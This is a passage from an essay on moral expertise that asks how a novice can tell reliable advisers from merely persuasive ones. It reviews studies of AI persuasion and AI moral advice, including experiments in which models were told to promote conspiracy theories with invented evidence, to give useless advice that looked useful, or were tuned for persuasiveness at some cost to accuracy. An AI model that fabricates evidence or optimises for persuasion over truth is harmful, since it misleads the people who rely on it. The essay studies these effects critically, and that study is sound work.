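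Singer's best-known arguments have this limit. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, a 2015 lecture, he describes much of his work as showing that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but do not condemn people who fail to save children abroad for a similar sum. Singer acknowledges that a reader could respond either by starting to give or by deciding that it is fine to let the child drown. Hardly anyone will do the second, but readers will reject it because of a moral judgement they already held, not because the argument rules it out.

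Okoro's skill is therefore good evidence that she knows the main positions on promises and can say what each one implies. It is some evidence that her own view is not plainly inconsistent. It is only slight evidence that she has started from the right premises, which are what she and Marsh disagree about.

The daughter can still make good use of a weak expert. Mintz-Woo proposes that philosophers work out the implications of rival views, and that other people then compare the results using their own values. Suppose the daughter dislikes Okoro's view because it sometimes allows her to act against her father's earlier wishes. Okoro might show her that Marsh's view also allows this, for instance if the daughter fell ill and nobody else could nurse her father. If every plausible view has that consequence, it gives her no reason to prefer Marsh's.

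Mintz-Woo also thinks an expert's role should depend on who else is in the conversation. Because Marsh is taking part, Okoro can reasonably argue for her own side. If the daughter were consulting Okoro alone, she should ask Okoro to set out several positions, including ones Okoro rejects.

### Learning from mistakes

Philosophers might still be experts in the way that people in many other professions are, through long training and practice. Rini notes that this argument doesn't require claiming that philosophers are less biased. But the analogy holds only if the training is similar in the ways that matter. She cites Weinberg and colleagues, who argue that philosophy does not provide the right sort of experience.

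In *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, Watson and Guidry-Grimes explain what the right sort might be, using the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback comes quickly and closely reflects a person's skill, so a surgeon can usually tell when she has made a mistake. In a wicked one, feedback is missing or distorted. Policymakers, for example, rarely learn whether a policy worked, because too many other things affect the outcome. Hospital ethics is also wicked, because ethicists help decide what the goal of a treatment should be, and so what would count as success.

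Watson and Guidry-Grimes nevertheless believe that hospital ethicists can become moral experts. Their own department contains a Kantian, a particularist, a pragmatist and someone who commits to no single approach, and they report that these four agree in the vast majority of cases. This is encouraging because it suggests that people with different theories can reach the same advice. But the four work in one hospital and share its basic rules, such as that a patient who is able to decide may refuse treatment. Their agreement could come from those rules, so it is weaker evidence about questions the rules do not cover.

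Watson and Guidry-Grimes propose better feedback as a remedy. It should come from suitable people at the right time, and not only from those who are satisfied or biased. It should also be regular enough to cover varied cases, and should cover the full range of an ethicist's skills. They warn against relying on satisfaction surveys, stray compliments or how long patients stay in hospital. The American certification exam for ethicists tests only minimal knowledge. Watson and Guidry-Grimes admit that it is hard to know whether any feedback reflects skill, so the original problem remains.

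As Andow argues, academic philosophers get a great deal of feedback, but much of it concerns their arguments. Singer remarks that teachers do not grade essays by whether they agree with them. This is fair, but it means a student can earn excellent marks for years while defending a false conclusion.

The daughter could ask each adviser how they have learned that their past advice was wrong. A nurse who went back to families a year later, including those who had ignored her advice, may have corrected many of her beliefs about guilt, exhaustion and how quickly residents settle, and Okoro may have corrected many weak arguments. Neither is likely to have had much feedback on how much a promise to a parent should matter.

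## How persuasiveness confounds the test

Okoro may have had little feedback on her moral judgement, but she has probably had plenty on how convincing people find her. Listeners nod or frown, students argue back, and people return for more advice or don't. Over the years she may have become much more persuasive without becoming a better judge. If she impresses the daughter, the reason might be good judgement or might be persuasiveness alone, a problem called the persuasion confound.

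### Five things a listener can run together

When the daughter tells her aunt that Okoro "was very good", she could mean several things. Okoro may have sounded good, speaking fluently and confidently. She may have answered every objection, so that none went without an apparent reply. She may have given a sound argument. She may understand why her answer is true. Or she may just be right. Any two of these can come apart:

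| Pair | A case of one without the other |
|---|---|
| Sounding good and answering every objection | A preacher gives a moving sermon on family duty and ignores all the questions afterwards. |
| Sounding good and giving a sound argument | A nervous student reads out a sound argument so badly that nobody can follow it. |
| Sounding good and understanding | An actor delivers a speech about forgiveness beautifully without grasping the reasons in it. |
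| Sounding good and being right | A boy mumbles that it is wrong to tease the new pupil, and he is right. |
| Answering every objection and giving a sound argument | A woman argues soundly that she must repay a loan, but has no reply to her clever brother's objection. |
| Answering every objection and understanding | A debater has memorised replies to twenty objections about lying, but is lost when a new case comes up. |
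| Answering every objection and being right | A defender of slavery has a reply to everything his audience says against it. |
| Giving a sound argument and understanding | A pupil copies a sound argument against torture from a book without seeing how its steps connect. |
| Giving a sound argument and being right | A man concludes that cheating is wrong because it brings bad luck. |
| Understanding and being right | A child believes, correctly, that a joke was cruel, but only because her mother told her so. |

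Some of these guarantee others, but not the other way round. If the premises of a sound argument guarantee its conclusion, anyone who gives one is right, and so is anyone who has moral understanding in Hills's sense. The daughter would therefore have her answer if she could tell that Okoro's argument was sound, or that Okoro understood the matter. But she can observe only how convincing Okoro seems and whether Okoro has a reply to each objection. An adviser can seem convincing and have every reply without being right, giving a sound argument or understanding the matter.

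### What a good performance is worth

The strength of a good performance as evidence of reliability depends on the probability that a reliable adviser would give one, divided by the probability that an unreliable adviser would. Suppose the daughter's town has 100 advisers, 20 of them reliable. Before Okoro says anything, the daughter should think there is a 0.2 probability that Okoro is reliable. Suppose also that 18 of the 20 reliable advisers (90%) would perform well at her kitchen table. How much she learns from a good performance then depends on how many of the 80 unreliable advisers would also perform well.

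| Unreliable advisers who perform well | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an adviser who performs well is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 80 (30%) | 3 | 18 in 42, or about 0.43 |
| 48 of 80 (60%) | 1.5 | 18 in 66, or about 0.27 |
| 72 of 80 (90%) | 1 | 18 in 90, or 0.20 |

These invented numbers show how the confound works. The reliable advisers are equally good in all three cases. The daughter learns less from a good performance only because more of the unreliable advisers can give one, and she can't tell from Okoro's own performance how many of them can. Even in the most favourable case, an adviser who performs well is more likely to be unreliable than reliable, because so many advisers were unreliable to begin with.

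Hearing Okoro argue again may not help much. If persuasiveness is a lasting trait, the 48 unreliable advisers who impress the daughter this week will also impress her next week, and still only 18 of the 66 advisers who impress her will be reliable.

A bad performance can be more informative than a good one. When 60% of unreliable advisers perform well, 34 of the 100 advisers perform badly and only two of those are reliable, so she has a good reason to look elsewhere if an adviser performs badly. When 90% of unreliable advisers perform well, ten advisers perform badly and two of them are reliable. That is the same proportion as in the whole town, so a bad performance, like a good one, gives her no evidence about whether an adviser is reliable.

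### How unreliable advisers come to perform well

In ancient Athens, people could pay to learn persuasion. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias, who teaches rhetoric, tells Socrates that he has often persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery when his brother and other doctors could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of physician, the assembly would appoint the orator. Socrates gets him to agree that this would work only on people who are ignorant of medicine. To persuade them, an orator therefore doesn't need to know medicine, only how to seem to know more than the doctor.

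In one of Gorgias's examples, he persuades a patient to accept what the doctor had recommended, so the patient is presumably better off. In the other, an orator competes with a doctor before an assembly, and his skill leads the audience to choose the wrong person. Like the assembly, the daughter is choosing whom to rely on.

Socrates then asks whether an orator could be equally ignorant about justice. Gorgias says that he would teach a pupil what is just if the pupil did not already know. Socrates replies that someone who has learned what is just will be just, and so will never misuse rhetoric. This contradicts Gorgias's earlier claim that some orators do misuse it. Polus, a younger man, protests that Gorgias was only ashamed to deny that an orator knows what is just. An orator who admitted to knowing nothing about right and wrong would lose his audience's trust, whereas admitting ignorance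 of medicine would not hurt his reputation. An unreliable moral adviser has the same motive to seem knowledgeable.

Once people can learn to seem expert, others will pay for it. Brewer warned of a lucrative market for demeanour, and Goldman notes that one already existed in the time of the sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric. Historians usually count Gorgias among them. The market is still robust in legal systems where each side presents its own case. A lawyer wants an expert witness whom the jury will believe. She can coach the witness, and she can also interview several experts and call the most convincing. If both sides call only experts who perform well, the jury can't use performance to tell which witnesses are reliable.

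Coaching is especially worrying when the expert wants something from the listener. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, concentrates on cases in which an expert's interests do not fully match the listener's, and the listener therefore has some reason not to trust the expert completely. For example, a doctor may want a patient to believe that a bad outcome was just one of those things. Guerrero thinks such cases are very common, and he lists four questions that a listener might need to answer:

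1. Is this person an expert in the field?
2. Is she more of an expert than her rival?
3. Does she believe that what she is saying is the truest thing she can say?
4. Is this particular piece of advice likely to be true?

An expert can be insincere, and a sincere expert can have a bias she is unaware of. Goldman's inference from a debate directly addresses only which expert knows more. Even if the daughter were right that Okoro knows more than Marsh, Okoro could still be telling her what she wants to hear.

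Guerrero also doubts that the inference answers the second question. He says a good coach would train an expert to reply confidently to every possible objection, even when the expert has nothing substantive to say. He thinks this can work almost without limit, because listeners are not judging the content of the replies. That seems right about the councillor and the steel bridge, but it is less clear for the daughter, who understands all of Okoro's words and might notice when a confident reply misses the point. But when she does not know which considerations matter, she may not notice.

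An adviser can also make people feel that everything makes sense. Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, argues that people treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have investigated enough, so they stop. This is usually sensible, because people who understand something can easily sort cases, see connections, produce explanations and pass them on, and this ease feels like clarity. But a manipulator can design a set of ideas that makes all of this easy without being true, and he has an advantage over honest teachers because he doesn't have to be accurate. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical targets that bureaucracies use to measure what is valuable.

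A moral adviser could do something similar by telling the daughter that every family decision is either loving or fearful. Keeping her promise would be fearful because she is afraid of feeling guilty, and moving her father would be loving. Within minutes she could apply the distinction to her neighbour's house and her brother's divorce, and explain it to her aunt. She would feel that she finally understood, so she would stop asking whether someone might keep a promise out of love. She would have acquired several of the abilities on Hills's list, or something that looks just like them, from an idea that may be worthless.

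### The argument about AI systems

A human adviser may need years to become persuasive, but a company can train an AI system to be persuasive and then offer it to millions of people. This suggests an argument against judging AI systems by how well they argue about moral questions:

1. Developers can train an AI system to produce moral arguments that listeners approve of.
2. Listeners' approval need not track moral truth.
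3. So systems that are reliable on moral questions and systems that are not will perform about equally well.
4. If they perform about equally well, the likelihood ratio of a good performance is close to 1.
5. So a good performance tells the listener little about whether a system is reliable.

The first two claims support the third less than they seem to. Approval can diverge from truth, but the likelihood ratio depends on how often it does. If listeners approved of bad moral arguments one time in ten, the first two claims would both be true, but a good performance would still be strong evidence. The argument therefore holds only if approval often diverges from truth and unreliable systems exploit this.

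The first premise has good support. Companies commonly train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, went further by training some models specifically to persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 policy positions. The researchers then measured participants' agreement with that position on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with a control group's.

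To make the systems more persuasive, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the average effect of two openly available models by 2.3 points. A small model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial system from OpenAI. The method added only about 0.6 points to the commercial systems. Developers could use the same method to choose moral arguments by predicting how listeners would rate them, though winning approval for a moral argument is not quite the same as changing someone's political opinion.

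### Persuasion and accuracy in factual claims

The second premise is harder to test without agreed answers to moral questions, but researchers can check factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and professional fact-checkers' ratings of a sample largely agreed with the model's.

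The methods that made systems more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most effective of eight instructions was to give plenty of facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than telling the system to be as persuasive as possible. When one version of GPT-4o followed this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it followed other instructions. Choosing replies by their predicted persuasive effect lowered the accuracy of the openly available models by about two percentage points.

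However, the false claims do not seem to have made the systems more persuasive. When the researchers told a system to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Conversations with more claims changed more minds, and the systems may have made more errors when they had to produce more claims. Also, in one comparison of models with the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so a listener comparing a very small model with a very large one could have learned something about their accuracy from how persuasive each was.

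*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments, three of which concerned British political issues. The 6,923 listeners held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

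On average, the AI systems moved listeners about 13 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for the elite debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. When the researchers contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the last experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

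The number of checkable claims in a conversation again predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also seemed almost unable to tell when a partner's claims were false. After each conversation they rated how far their partner had lied or made things up, and these ratings barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Listeners' approval is therefore a poor guide to whether factual claims are true, at least when listeners are reading quickly and cannot look anything up.

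### A system that always has an answer

Goldman's councillor learned something from Holt's silence when Reyes cited the load test. A fluent AI system is rarely silent, because it can produce an ostensible rebuttal to any objection, whether or not a good one exists. If Marsh and Okoro were both AI systems, each would be something like Guerrero's perfectly coached expert, answering every point the other made for as long as the daughter kept reading. Reliable and unreliable systems would both be almost certain to answer every objection, so the fact that a system had done so would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

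Speed, which Goldman treated with caution, is no better as a sign of expertise. In the 2026 experiments, the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words in less than a second. The AI systems would have replied just as quickly to a devastating objection from the listener.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the AI systems when they had to write at human speed and length. The systems then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and were only as persuasive as elite debaters who had spent about eight hours practising with a coaching tool. Listeners rated the slower systems' arguments about 12 points out of 100 weaker. The same models were used in both conditions, so they had the same knowledge in each. The listeners may have been right that the shorter conversations contained a weaker case, but anyone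 who used the strength of the case to measure the models' knowledge would have given the same models two different scores.

The daughter may still notice when a system changes the subject or contradicts what it told her ten minutes ago, but to learn more than that, she would have to judge whether its replies are good.

### Whether truth is easier to argue for

Aristotle was more optimistic about persuasion than Plato. In the *Rhetoric* he argues that true and just positions are naturally easier to argue for than their opposites, so when an audience reaches the wrong decision, the speakers on the right side must have argued badly. If he is right, the third step of the AI argument fails. Unreliable systems have to defend false conclusions more often than reliable ones do, so they should perform worse on average, and a good performance should have a likelihood ratio above 1.

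Aristotle's claim is most plausible when the speakers are equally skilled, since a much better speaker may well win with the worse case. Having the same AI model argue both sides can hold skill constant. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then talked to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check. The table gives the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, for five of the versions they tested.

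| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the researchers let the models invent evidence, the side with the truth had no consistent advantage in average belief change. Participants who talked to GPT-4o rated its arguments as somewhat stronger when it argued for the conspiracy theory. But a combined rating across all four experiments slightly favored the arguments against the conspiracy theory, so it is unclear which side people generally thought had argued better.

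Some details support Aristotle. Arguing against a theory was more likely to produce a very large change of mind than arguing for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, participants who had come to believe a theory more strongly ended up believing it less than they had at the start. But the researchers also told these participants that the AI had misled them, so this was not an equal comparison.

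Truth seems to have an advantage in persuasion, as Aristotle thought, when the speaker has to stick to the facts. The best evidence is that when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it did much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but about as well as before at arguing against them. Sometimes it refused to promote the theory, or began to and ended up arguing against it. Even when it complied, it was only about two-thirds as persuasive as before. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion.

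Aristotle's reply therefore holds better for honest speakers than for speakers in general, which limits how much it helps the daughter. The researchers could hold the model to accurate claims because it could roughly distinguish accurate factual claims from inaccurate ones. If an adviser says that a refusal lapses when the person who made it no longer understands it, no fact-checker can tell her whether that is true. An unreliable adviser can use a false moral premise as freely as the unconstrained models used false evidence, and may sincerely believe it.

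### Whether training on human moral thought makes a system reliable

Another reply to the AI argument is that these systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including novels, court judgments, advice columns and moral philosophy. If people are at all reliable on moral questions, a system that has learned how thoughtful people reason about them may be somewhat reliable too. The people whose ratings shape the system also have basic moral knowledge, so they would probably not reward an argument for cruelty, however fluent.

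This point is reasonable for easy questions but weaker for questions on which human writing is divided, such as what the daughter owes her father. A system could learn from that writing to present both Marsh's argument and Okoro's well without learning which is right.

Even where the reply succeeds, the system's skill at arguing is still not evidence that it is reliable. Suppose that training on human writing makes 60 out of 100 AI systems reliable, and that all 100 argue well. The daughter should then think there is a 0.6 probability that her system is reliable, both before and after she reads its arguments. Her reason for trusting it would be her knowledge of how developers build such systems.

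A system's skill at arguing would itself be evidence of good judgement only if training tended to improve the two together. This is possible, since the larger models in the 2025 experiments improved in persuasion and accuracy together. Such a link would help someone choose between a clumsy system and a fluent one, but it would help much less with a choice between two fluent systems, which is what most people now face.

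A system's arguments may also fail to reflect what it has learned. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, the instructions to promote a conspiracy theory explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations, and about 41% of the claims it made for the theories were false. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% and usually argued against the theory instead, so participants' belief in it fell by 14 points. A listener who hears a fluent moral argument from an AI system therefore needs to know the system's instructions as well as what it has learned. This is Guerrero's question about sincerity in a new form, and the person with an interest in the answer may be whoever wrote the instructions.

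### Why the factual results do not settle the matter for ethics

These experiments support the AI argument only indirectly, because they measured how far listeners changed their minds about a policy, a donation or a conspiracy theory. Listeners were not asked to infer which of two speakers was the better judge, which is the inference Goldman's councillor makes. Someone can change their mind after a conversation and still doubt that the speaker is an expert. Experiments on how people rate moral advice from AI systems come closer to the daughter's situation.

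The fact-checks in the political experiments also covered the claims in each conversation but not its conclusion. Whether Britain should adopt a policy depends partly on values, and a speaker could use false statistics to support a policy that was right. So the evidence that persuasiveness and accuracy diverge is about the claims used in an argument. Costello and colleagues did check the conclusions, but they chose a subject on which most conclusions were false and nearly all were about facts.

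The AI systems seem to have persuaded people largely by producing checkable claims very quickly, which may also help them less in ethics. The daughter and her advisers already agree on the facts, so a system would have far fewer useful ones to add. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to reframe the issue in moral terms persuaded people less than models simply told to be persuasive. Perhaps fluent systems have less of an advantage when the disagreement is about values. But those conversations were about public policy, and a system might do better with someone who has come to it for moral advice.

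People who cannot spot false claims about facts, which someone could look up, are not necessarily even worse at spotting false moral premises. Someone who reads a false statistic about hospital waiting times usually knows nothing to compare it with. But when the daughter reads that a refusal lapses once a person stops understanding it, she can think of the patient who refused a blood transfusion before falling unconscious. She has some evidence of her own on moral questions, though it is weakest on the question she needs help with.

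Nobody knows, then, how often an unreliable AI system would give a moral argument that impresses someone like her. To measure this, researchers would need systems they knew to be unreliable on moral questions, and to identify those systems they would need questions with answers that everyone accepts. They could use questions about slavery or torture, but listeners already know those answers and would rarely fall for an argument on the wrong side. Listeners could easily fall for a wrong argument on a question like the daughter's, but researchers would have no agreed answer to help them tell reliable systems from unreliable ones.

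## How people rate and follow moral arguments written by AI

Researchers have no agreed answer to a question like the daughter's, but they can study how people respond to moral arguments from AI systems. In some experiments, people rate explanations or advice without knowing who wrote them. In others, people read advice about a moral question, and the researchers check whether the advice changed their answers. The results can differ, because someone may admire an argument and keep her own view, or change her mind after reading advice she thought was weak.

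### Rating explanations without knowing the author

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of moral explanations written by people and by AI. The researchers described ten acts, including a robbery at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each was or was not wrong. For each act, they kept the best student answer and the first answer from GPT-4, then the most powerful model behind ChatGPT. They then showed the answers in pairs to American adults, 286 of whom passed the researchers' checks.

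For each pair, participants chose which answer they agreed with more and which author seemed more intelligent, trustworthy, virtuous and so on, or said they had no preference. Only seven guessed that a computer had written some of the answers. Over the ten pairs, participants chose GPT-4 over the student as more intelligent by an average margin of three pairs, and agreed more with its answer by an average margin of two. They also chose GPT-4 more often as rational, trustworthy, virtuous, fair and "a better person". There was no clear difference on compassion, emotion or bias.

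Much like Goldman's councillor, these participants drew conclusions about an author from a few sentences. People who favoured GPT-4 on one quality also tended to favour it on the others, so they may have been reporting a single overall impression. They already knew that armed robbery is wrong, and both answers in that pair condemned it. People liked how GPT-4 explained a verdict that everyone accepts, but we don't know whether they would have noticed if it had explained a mistaken one.

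A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the gap to style. Aharoni and colleagues' data make this plausible. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, and the students' averaged 324. The student who wrote about the robbery said that it had "affected the other man immensely", while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". When participants learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, most could tell which, and 70% said that the two kinds of answer differed in word choice, the same share that mentioned length.

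If style does explain the gap, the participants were mostly rewarding answers that sounded good. Aharoni and colleagues point out that style and content are hard to separate, because readers infer a writer's meaning from word choice. That is fair, since naming the right that a robber violates makes an answer more formal but also helps explain why the robbery is wrong. But a system that has learned the vocabulary of moral philosophy can name a right whether or not it has identified the correct one.

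People may also rate the same argument differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2025) collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from older OpenAI models, and had 230 other people judge them. In dilemmas such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, participants preferred the models' justifications. However, they agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written. This was still true when the researchers shortened a model's answers and added typing errors to make them look more human.

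### Advice compared with a newspaper ethicist's

Outperforming undergraduates is not very impressive. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPT model first with ordinary Americans and then with an expert ethicist, which is a much harder test. In the first study, people agreed with the model's moral explanations more often than with those of ordinary Americans, and rated them as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes these differences as small.

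The second study compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. The 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Only the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, showed each of 404 people one question from an advice column, with the columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. On average, participants found ChatGPT's reply more balanced, complete and empathetic. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, asked online participants, business students and a panel of experts how useful they found advice from GPT-4 and from Appiah. According to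 Scientific American, they found no significant difference. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine that readers should be cautious about such studies because the questions in Appiah's column are so hard.

Nobody has a list of right answers to those questions. A participant rates one reply as more correct than another because it seems so to her, which depends on her own moral opinions and on how well the reply is written. Suppose 70 out of 100 readers already think that a promise like the daughter's lapses, and the other 30 think it still binds. If two replies are equally well argued, and each reader marks the one she agrees with as correct, the reply that the promise lapses will win by 70 to 30, whichever answer is right. A developer could therefore raise a system's ratings by training it to give popular answers.

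The comparison with Appiah also doesn't settle how well GPT-4o judges moral dilemmas. If he is a moral expert and readers rate GPT-4o at least as highly, then either GPT-4o judges these dilemmas about as well as he does, or readers' ratings don't reliably distinguish experts from non-experts. The ratings would look the same in both cases, so we would need other evidence of how well GPT-4o judges to decide between them, which is what the ratings were supposed to provide.

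### Following advice on everyday dilemmas

People who rate advice highly may still not follow it. In an early study, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether people follow ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem. The advice was inconsistent, but participants' judgments moved toward whichever advice they read, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

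Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, investigated whether advice changes people's minds because they find the reasons convincing or because they defer to the adviser. They ran three studies with British adults recruited online, using problems that people might really ask a chatbot about instead of runaway trolley dilemmas.

In the first study, 189 people read six dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, but then finds it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice in favour of each option, and each participant read either the selfish or the altruistic advice for all six dilemmas. Some read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy.

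On a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one, participants who had read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who had read altruistic advice. Participants rated Shields as a somewhat more reliable adviser than ChatGPT, but his name made no detectable difference to their answers. Because nobody answered without reading advice, the study cannot show whether the selfish advice made people more selfish, the altruistic advice made them more altruistic, or both.

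Participants' ratings of the advice differed much more than their answers did. On average, they rated the quality of the altruistic advice 78.9 out of 100 and that of the selfish advice 39.2. GPT-4o wrote both, so the difference cannot be due to the author's ability. Anyone who treated these ratings as a measure of GPT-4o's moral judgement would conclude that it was a good adviser in one condition and a poor one in the other.

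Participants probably rated the advice partly by its verdict, but they may also have noticed that the selfish arguments were worse. The argument for selling the laptop online is that the extra $100 would be useful and the uncle will probably understand, but it barely addresses the agreement with him. Perhaps no writer could have made a strong case for breaking that agreement, as Aristotle would expect. The study cannot separate these explanations, because the verdict and the argument always changed together.

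It can be reasonable to rate advisers by their verdicts. Someone who is confident that the uncle should get his laptop has good reason to think less of an adviser who disagrees. But, as with Nguyen's method, the daughter can rate advisers this way only on questions she can already answer, and she can't yet answer the one about her own promise.

### An adviser that had just talked nonsense

In the second study, Landes and colleagues told 490 people that they were testing an experimental system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. Participants first answered several dilemmas, including either the laptop case or one about a used car. They then asked AdviceAI for help with problems they chose. Some got useful answers. For the others, the researchers had instructed the model to give advice that looked useful but wasn't. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't pulling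 their weight, AdviceAI recommended choosing an anthem for the project, holding daily interpretive dance sessions and keeping at least three kinds of potted plant.

On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useful version 38 on average and the useless version −33. They then read AdviceAI's advice about the laptop or the car, which GPT-4o had written for the first study, and answered that dilemma again.

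The useless version persuaded people about as well as the useful one. According to the researchers' statistical model, selfish advice moved answers about 18 points toward the selfish option in both groups. Altruistic advice moved them away from that option by about 6 points in the group with the useful version and 11 points in the group with the useless one, but that difference could be due to chance.

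Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. These participants had just seen an extremely poor record, but it made no detectable difference to how far they followed the adviser. They also seem to have forgiven it quickly, since the average rating of the useless version rose from −33 to about 1 after one sensible piece of moral advice.

The participants may have behaved reasonably, though. A good reason is still good when its source has just given bad advice, so if they were assessing the reasons for themselves, they did not need to consider how reliable AdviceAI was. Alternatively, they may have followed the advice simply because it looked sensible.

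### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Landes and colleagues designed their third study to separate these possibilities. All 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI and then read a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group also read the reasons from the earlier studies. Another read no reasons, but a neutral description of the dilemma followed the recommendation to make the text equally long. The last group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

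The table shows how far answers moved on the 100-point scale in the last two studies. Some figures are calculated from the averages and model estimates that Landes and colleagues report.

| Study | Advice | Average change in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Selfish, from the useful version | 18 points toward the advice |
| Second | Selfish, from the useless version | 18 points toward the advice |
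| Second | Altruistic, from the useful version | 6 points toward the advice |
| Second | Altruistic, from the useless version | 11 points toward the advice |
| Third | Selfish, with good reasons | about 10 points toward the advice |
| Third | Selfish, with no reasons | 7 points toward the advice |
| Third | Selfish, with absurd reasons | 7 points away from the advice |

The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice as long as it "seems good enough", and stop if they notice something obviously wrong. They add that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl independently found something similar in *Justification optional* (2026), where a short justification did not make ChatGPT's advice on a sacrificial dilemma more persuasive.

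Good reasons may still have helped a little. Landes and colleagues planned the third study to detect a difference in final answers of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly nine points, so they could easily have missed a real advantage of three points. The effect sizes are also uncertain. Selfish advice with good reasons, from the useful version, moved people about 18 points in the second study but only about 10 in the third.

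It is also hard to give someone no reasons at all in a case like the laptop. The neutral description mentioned both offers, and anyone can see that $300 is more than $200. Participants may have changed their answers because they thought again about the money, not because of AdviceAI's recommendation. The written reasons would then have added little, because the main reason was already obvious. A dilemma with a strong consideration that most people overlook would be a better test of whether good reasons help.

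The researchers had not predicted that the absurd reasons would push people away from the advice, and they ask readers to interpret this effect cautiously. But the advice with absurd reasons clearly persuaded people less than the bare recommendation did.

Participants rated AdviceAI as more trustworthy when it gave good reasons than when it gave none, and they were more likely to report that the reasons had made them rethink. But their answers moved by about the same amount in both cases. The high ratings that Dillion and colleagues found for GPT-4o therefore do not show how far people would follow its advice, and people may follow advice that they rate less highly.

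### An experiment in which reasons mattered

Another recent experiment points the other way. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a series of dilemmas resembling the trolley problem. Some participants joined a video call with six other people, not knowing that all six were following a script, and heard four of them answer before answering themselves. Others heard recordings in a robotic voice, which they believed was an AI system. Some of this second group heard only answers, while the rest also heard a sentence or two about an ethical principle. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what the researchers took to be accepted moral norms.

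The researchers report that people conformed to the AI much more when it gave reasons, by 0.8 standard deviations. They found no significant difference in conformity between the AI with reasons and the six people. But 56% of the answers participants gave aloud on the video call differed from those they wrote on their private forms, compared with only 2.6% among participants who heard the AI's reasons. Participants who agreed with the AI therefore seem to have meant it, while many who agreed with the group were probably avoiding a public disagreement.

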